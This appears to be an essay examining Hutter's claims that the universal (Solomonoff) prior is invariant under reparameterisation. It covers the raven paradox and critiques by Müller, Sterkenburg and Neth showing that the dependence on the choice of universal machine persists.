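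This repairs the code only for squaring. Cubing would need another instruction, as would every other relabelling. The reference machine can already carry out any instruction that can be written as a program, so relabelling by any simple f adds at most about the length of the instruction "apply f to the following" to the shortest program.

Banerjee gives a less obvious example of the same effect. Instead of naming a string x directly, we can describe a rearrangement of all strings that leaves only x in place. A program can recover x from the rearrangement by searching for the string that doesn't move. It can also construct such a rearrangement from x, essentially by flipping the last bit of every string except x. Because a program of fixed length can translate in each direction, the probability that a random program describes such a rearrangement for x equals the universal prior of x, up to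 a constant factor.

### The proof for merged hypotheses

Suppose next that f sends many detailed hypotheses x to one coarser hypothesis y, as when we forget the order of the draws and keep only the count. Converting the detailed prior means adding up the weights:

P(y) = the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x with f(x) = y.

Applying the rule directly gives 2^(−K(y)). Hutter shows that these agree up to a constant factor by bounding P(y) from both sides.

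The lower bound requires only one member of the group. A program can go through all the detailed hypotheses in a fixed order and stop at the first one, x, that f sends to y. It finds x from y and f alone, so the complexity of x is at most K(y) + K(f) + c. Since P(y) includes the weight of x, P(y) can't be smaller than 2^(−K(y)) by more than a constant factor.

A very large group doesn't collect too much weight either. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses, each with a complexity of 30 bits, merge into y. Their total weight is 2^10 · 2^(−30) = 2^(−20). We can specify y without saying which of the 1,024 we mean, which saves 10 bits. So y has a program of about 20 bits, and applying the rule directly to y gives roughly the same weight.

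Hutter's general version is a coding bound. It holds for any weights P(y) that add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below:

K(y) ≤ −log₂ P(y) + K(P) + c.

The merged weights meet both conditions. They add up to at most 1 because each detailed hypothesis belongs to only one group. To approximate them from below, we run all programs, apply f to each output, and raise the total for its group whenever a new or shorter program appears. Besides some fixed instructions, this procedure needs only a program for f, so K(P) is at most about K(f). P(y) is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)). Hutter uses the same bound to argue that no other prior predicts much better, because no prior with a short program can give any hypothesis much more weight than the universal prior does.

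The 1,000 draws from the urn illustrate the result. There are about 2^995 sequences with exactly 500 black balls. A program can specify one of them by giving the count, which takes about K(500) bits, and then the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that count, which takes about 995 bits. Each sequence therefore weighs at least about 2^(−K(500)−995), and all of them together weigh at least about 2^(−K(500)). By the upper bound, they can't weigh much more. The count of 500 gets about the same weight when we apply the rule to counts, so the large number of sequences no longer gives it an advantage.

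The same argument applies to the ravens. Many triples of black, white and coloured shares have the black share θ, and the one with no coloured ravens takes only a few more bits to specify than θ does. The total weight of these triples is therefore 2^(−K(θ)) up to a constant factor.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs require f to have a short program, and Hutter claims invariance only for such maps, although the principle as he states it requires agreement under every one-to-one relabelling. An arbitrary relabelling might swap 1/2 with a number whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. An urn that is simple under one labelling would then be extremely complex under the other and have a correspondingly lower weight.

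For regrouping, a program must also be able to decide whether f(x) = y. This is easy when x and y are finite strings. Hutter extends the result to parameters by assuming that each has a standard code, a finite string that names it. A fraction's code can be its numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients also have standard codes, which is enough to compare θ = 1/2 with its square root. But no program can decide in general whether two other programs generate the same real number, and Hutter doesn't explain how to choose a standard code for all computable values. As written, the regrouping proof covers only parameters that have such a code. The argument for the square root is less affected, because it only requires chaining programs together, not testing whether two numbers are equal.

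### Confirming that all ravens are black

Hutter discusses another advantage of point weights alongside invariance. The hypothesis that all ravens are black corresponds to θ = 1. Any density gives this single value probability zero, and Bayes' rule only multiplies that probability, so it stays zero. After seeing a million ravens, all black, a person who started from a density can be confident that θ is at least 0.99, but she is still certain that it is less than 1.

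We might avoid the unobservable θ by asking only about the ravens. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen n ravens, all black, assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to the next k also being black. This goes to zero as k grows, so she is certain that an endless series of ravens will include an exception. The philosopher Patrick Maher had argued that assuming a finite number of ravens is enough to avoid this problem. Rathmanner and Hutter reply with a population of a million ravens, of which 1,000 have been observed, all black. The probability that the rest are black too is then 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, whereas scientists who had seen that many without an exception would take the generalisation seriously.

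The simplest remedy is to put half of the prior probability on θ = 1 and spread the other half uniformly. After n black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten ravens and about 99% after a hundred. The probability that the eleventh raven is not black is 1/144, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule. A single raven of another colour rules out θ = 1, and from then on the predictions are the same as under the uniform prior.

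But someone might also want to confirm that no ravens are black, that a coin is fair, or that a die shows six with probability 1/6. Hutter regards the universal prior as the natural next step, since it gives positive weight to every computable value and a large weight to simple values such as 0, 1/2 and 1. Each black raven multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by its θ, so every value below 1 loses weight relative to θ = 1, whose probability tends to 1.

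How close it gets after a realistic number of ravens depends on the prior. The value θ = 1 − 10^(−100) also has a short program, and no feasible number of black ravens would noticeably lower its weight relative to θ = 1, so its share of the final probability depends almost entirely on the prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter extend the argument to a world that also contains objects other than ravens. They consider the shares of black ravens, non-black ravens, other black objects, and everything else. "All ravens are black" then means that the share of non-black ravens is zero. A uniform density gives this condition probability zero, but its universal weight is positive because many simple combinations of shares satisfy it. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that Solomonoff's full predictor assigns to it also approaches one under any computable process that produces the observations, even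 if the draws are not independent. Rathmanner and Hutter leave open whether the predictor gives the right amount of support at each step, for example much less for a white sock than for a black raven.

*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) proves that at some steps, seeing a black raven lowers the predictor's belief that all ravens are black. Nicod's criterion is the principle that seeing a black raven always supports that hypothesis. The paper concludes that the principle is wrong, and an older example by the statistician I. J. Good, which Rathmanner and Hutter retell, makes this plausible. Suppose we live either in a world with 100 ravens, all black, or in one with 1,000 black ravens and a white one, and each world also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so finding one is evidence that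 a white raven exists. The 2015 paper also proves that black ravens lower the belief only finitely many times if the observations form a computable sequence without any randomness and the prior is rescaled to total 1.

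## What invariance up to a constant factor does and does not give

Suppose two people use the universal prior on the same reference machine, but one describes the urn by θ and the other by √θ. Hutter's proof puts a fixed limit on the ratio between the weights they give to any one urn. The weight of an event such as "θ is at most 1/4" is the sum of the weights of the urns it covers, so the same limit holds for every event. If both people rescale their weights to add up to 1, the limit grows to at most its square. That squared limit still holds after they update on any data, because Bayes' rule multiplies an urn's weight by the same number for both people.

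Indifference puts no such limit on how much two priors can differ. The probability that θ is at most one in a million is 10^(−6) if θ is uniform and 10^(−3) if √θ is uniform, a factor of a thousand. For "at most one in a trillion" the factor is a million. The same happens with long runs of draws. A million white balls in a row have a probability of about 0.000001 if θ is uniform and about 0.0009 if √θ is uniform.

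The gain is smaller for a single draw. These priors' predictions for the next draw never differ by more than the factor of about two that separates them after a long run of white balls. So for the square root, indifference already gives agreement up to a constant factor about the next draw, which is what people most often ask about.

### How large the constant can be

Many of the disagreements that discredited indifference amount to only a small constant factor. Bertrand's three answers, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, are within a factor of two of each other, and so are the two answers for the urn. A rule that guarantees agreement only up to a constant factor can allow all of them. If the factor is at most 1,000 and one person's probability for "θ is at most 1/4" is 1/4, another person's can be anything from 0.00025 to 0.99925.

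The factor for a particular relabelling may be small. If squaring and taking a square root each add five bits to a program on the chosen machine, the factor is at most 32. But Hutter's general results leave the constants unspecified. He asks only that they be "of reasonable size", and counts 100 as reasonable, 2^30 as possibly reasonable and 2^500 as unreasonable. When such a constant counts bits of program length, it goes into the exponent, so 100 bits allow the weights to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

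Hutter calls these constants "fudges" and lists them among the problems of the approach. Rathmanner and Hutter are less careful. They include both kinds of invariance in their closing list of advantages without the word "approximately", and they describe the universal prior as "completely objective".

### A new parameter is a new machine

Fixing a machine makes the choice of parameter matter less, but we still have to choose the machine, which is the same choice again. The person who works with √θ on a machine U gives each urn a weight that depends on the shortest program that makes U print √θ. Let V be a machine that runs its program on U and squares the output. A program makes V print θ exactly when it makes U print √θ, so using the universal prior on √θ with U gives every urn the same weight as using it on θ with V. V is also universal, since a program can take a square root at the end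 to cancel the squaring.

A disagreement about the choice of parameter can be treated as a disagreement about the choice of universal machine, and the same guarantee holds in both cases. Any universal machine can run another's programs once it has a translator (a compiler or interpreter), and the translator's length limits how much the complexities measured on the two machines can differ.

This limit depends on the pair of machines, and no single limit holds for all pairs. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes how to build one. If a string s records the results of a million coin tosses, a random program on an ordinary machine prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s if its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise drop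 the leading 1 and run the rest on the ordinary machine. This second machine is universal, and it prints s with probability above 1/2.

The same trick can give "θ is at most 1/4" almost any probability. Suppose a machine prints 1/8 if its program is 0, and requires ten 1s in front of every ordinary program. The value θ = 1/8 then has weight 1/2, while all other values together have at most about 1/1,000. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the probability that θ is at most 1/4 is above 99%. If program 0 prints 7/8 instead, that probability is below 1%.

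Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why invariance "up to a constant" is easy to overrate. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, the difference can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of machines. A person facing one urn and one question is in the second situation.

### Natural machines

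Rathmanner and Hutter regard the machines that favour a particular string as a "philosophical nuisance", since building one requires knowing the string beforehand. They propose using only natural machines, meaning those without extreme biases. They illustrate such a bias with a programming language that stores a long random string under the name j. "Print j" is a short program in that language, but its translation into the processor's own instructions has to contain the whole string.

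They formally define a machine as natural if a short interpreter for it exists on an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on one, and that picking the most natural machine for the purpose is "obviously a circular endeavor". They argue instead that the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural, because short interpreters then keep all the complexities close together. This excludes Müller's second machine, whose interpreter has to contain a million random bits, but not a machine with a built-in squaring step, which takes only a few bits to describe. The person who uses θ and the person who uses √θ differ only by such a step, so requiring a natural machine doesn't settle their disagreement.

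Müller tried to remove the circularity by weighting machines according to how easily other machines can imitate them. His second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, whereas the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the second. This suggested that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate, so he considered a random walk among universal machines. After reading one random bit, a machine behaves from then on like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If the fraction of time the walk spends at each machine settled down in the long run, those fractions could serve as weights. Averaging over the machines with these weights would give every string a probability that doesn't depend on a particular choice of machine.

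The shares do not exist, because Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each of which passes to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, and a walk that enters the chain may never leave it. For some restricted sets of machines the shares do exist, but they also exist for the set we get by systematically renaming all the outputs, and the two sets give different probabilities. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity. Relabelling θ as √θ is such a renaming, so his argument applies directly to the problem that the universal prior was supposed to solve.

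### Waiting for the data

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once enough data have come in. The amount needed depends on the constant and on the hypotheses. Suppose that two machines give weights that differ by up to 2^10 in either direction. One machine might give 2^10 times more weight than the other to a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads, and 2^10 times less to a fair coin, so the odds between the two coins can differ by 2^20, or about a million. If the chance of heads is 3/4, each toss multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 2^0.189 on average. It then takes 20/0.189, or about 106 tosses, to offset the difference.

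That is not many tosses, but telling a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads from a fair one would take about 69,000. If the weights differed by a factor of 2^100 in either direction, telling even the 3/4 coin from a fair one would take over 1,000.

Hutter has a more general result, in which the error of each prediction is a squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. Summed over an infinite sequence, the expected error is at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the process that generates the data. Moving to a machine with a 100-bit interpreter raises this limit by at most about 69. A poor choice of machine therefore adds only a finite amount of expected error, but we can't tell from the bound when that error will occur.

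The timing matters because many hypotheses agree about everything seen so far. Suppose the first thousand balls are black. "Every ball is black" and "the first thousand balls are black and the rest white" both gave these draws probability 1, so the odds between them are the same as in the prior. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. On an ordinary machine, the program for "all emeralds are green" is shorter than the program for "all emeralds are grue", but on another universal machine it can be longer, and the two machines then give different predictions for the next emerald.

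Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, and he proposes including background knowledge to fix this. We can give the machine everything we already know as an extra input, so that hypotheses count as simple if they are simple relative to that knowledge. Alternatively, we can put our knowledge in front of the observations and predict how the combined sequence continues. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that we could even include all of science, which would make the sequence long enough for the choice of machine to have little effect.

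This is sensible advice for working scientists, who always have some background knowledge, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of what to believe about θ without relevant knowledge. A longer sequence doesn't help by itself. A library of facts about chemistry and birds can leave the odds between two hypotheses about an urn almost unchanged. Sterkenburg's observation also still applies, because once the longer sequence is fixed, for any continuation we choose, some machine will produce it.

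### Convergence and computation

The universal priors for different machines agree in the long run, as Neth explains. Each prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so both give probability zero to the same events. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that if two people start with these priors and see the same growing data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. The exceptions form a set of sequences to which both priors give probability zero, though Sterkenburg points out that every pair of priors has such exceptions.

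But nobody can compute a universal prior, and defenders answer that objection by recommending computable approximations. Neth's dilemma is that the two answers conflict. He uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable rule for predicting the next bit, there is a program that works out at each step which bit the rule gives the lower probability and prints that bit. The rule never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. For example, if the rule always gives both bits probability 1/2 and the program prints 0 whenever there is a tie, the sequence is all zeros.

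Every computable approximation therefore rules out some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different ones, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such cases at least one of the priors assigns positive probability to the two becoming as far apart as possible when updated on the same evidence. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind of assumption about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

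Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. If he is right, we can't escape the dilemma by saying that our real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximations are only tools for calculating. But the dilemma seems sound to me only as an objection to guarantees, since two approximations may well agree in practice. Sterkenburg's objection is harder to dismiss. For any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation to the universal prior. The advice to approximate that prior therefore rules out no computable method, and arguing for a particular machine amounts to arguing for particular assumptions about the data.

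Convergence also requires that the data not depend on what the person believes. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of machine can do permanent harm to an agent whose observations depend on its actions. The prior can lead the agent to expect disaster from any departure from a fixed routine, so it never departs from the routine and never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

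### Indifference over programs

Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of Occam's razor from indifference over programs depends on how they count the programs. They give all 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits the same probability. Bits after the end of an L-bit program have no effect, so all 2^(ℓ−L) strings that begin with the program count towards its weight. With ℓ = 10, a 3-bit program has 128 continuations and a 9-bit program has 2, so the shorter one gets 64 times the weight.

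The weights come from counting each continuation as a separate possibility, even though the machine never reads the extra bits. Someone who counted each working program once would give the 3-bit and the 9-bit program equal weight. This is the disagreement between sequences and counts again. Equal weight on the programs is impossible if the list is infinite, but that doesn't show that ignorance is a reason to count continuations instead.

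Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, found that 0 and 1 don't need to be equally probable. Suppose we write programs by tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The ten-bit program 1111111111 then has a probability of about 0.35, and the three-bit program 000 has a probability of 0.001, so shorter programs are no longer more probable in general. But we can get the old prior back by changing the machine. The new machine reads the tosses in pairs, skips any pair that matches, and treats heads-tails as 0 and tails-heads as 1. These two pairs each have probability 0.09, so the remaining bits are fair, and the machine can pass them to U.

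Sterkenburg's theorem extends this to every computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With any such source, the suitable universal machines together yield exactly the same set of priors as with a fair coin. His proof takes more care than the example because the new machine must be universal in a strict sense. He concludes that the links to indifference and to Occam's razor, insofar as they depend on the fair coin, are artefacts of one way of writing the definition.

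A fair coin with an unrestricted choice of machine is no more neutral than a biased one. A defender could insist on a natural machine as well as a fair coin, but any neutrality would then come from the naturalness of the machine.

The weights on individual hypotheses are just as flexible. Solomonoff's full predictor averages over a list of hypotheses that includes averages of other hypotheses, so we can move weight from single hypotheses to an average that contains them without changing any prediction. Sterkenburg uses this to show that every such predictor can be written with weights that a program can compute exactly, and also with weights that match or exceed 2^(−K) up to a constant factor. Hutter had argued that 2^(−K) is the best choice of weights, and Sterkenburg calls this optimality meaningless. In his 2026 chapter he adds that these predictors provably succeed because they give every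 sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any rival on the list gives it, and that simplicity plays no further part in the proof.

### Predicting without parameters

Hutter is mainly interested in prediction, and the full predictor assigns probabilities directly to sequences of observations. Somebody still has to decide how to write the observations down, even though the predictor needs no θ and so seems to avoid the choice between θ and √θ. Neth mentions this decision in a footnote and sets it aside, because he considers the choice of machine a more direct form of the same worry.

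Laplace's rule shows how much the decision can matter. Suppose ten draws alternate between black and white balls, starting with black. A person who records colours has seen five of each and gives black a probability of 1/2 on the next draw. Another person records whether each ball differs from the one before. She has seen nine differences in nine comparisons, so the rule gives a probability of 10/11 to another difference, and therefore to a black ball.

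The full predictor handles this better than Laplace's rule, since a short program can produce the alternating pattern in either notation. If a short program translates between two notations, the probabilities of any sequence of draws under the two notations differ by at most a constant factor. But using the second notation with machine U is the same as using the first with a machine that runs U and then translates its output into colours. The choice of notation is therefore again a choice of machine, and it can determine the prediction for the first few draws.
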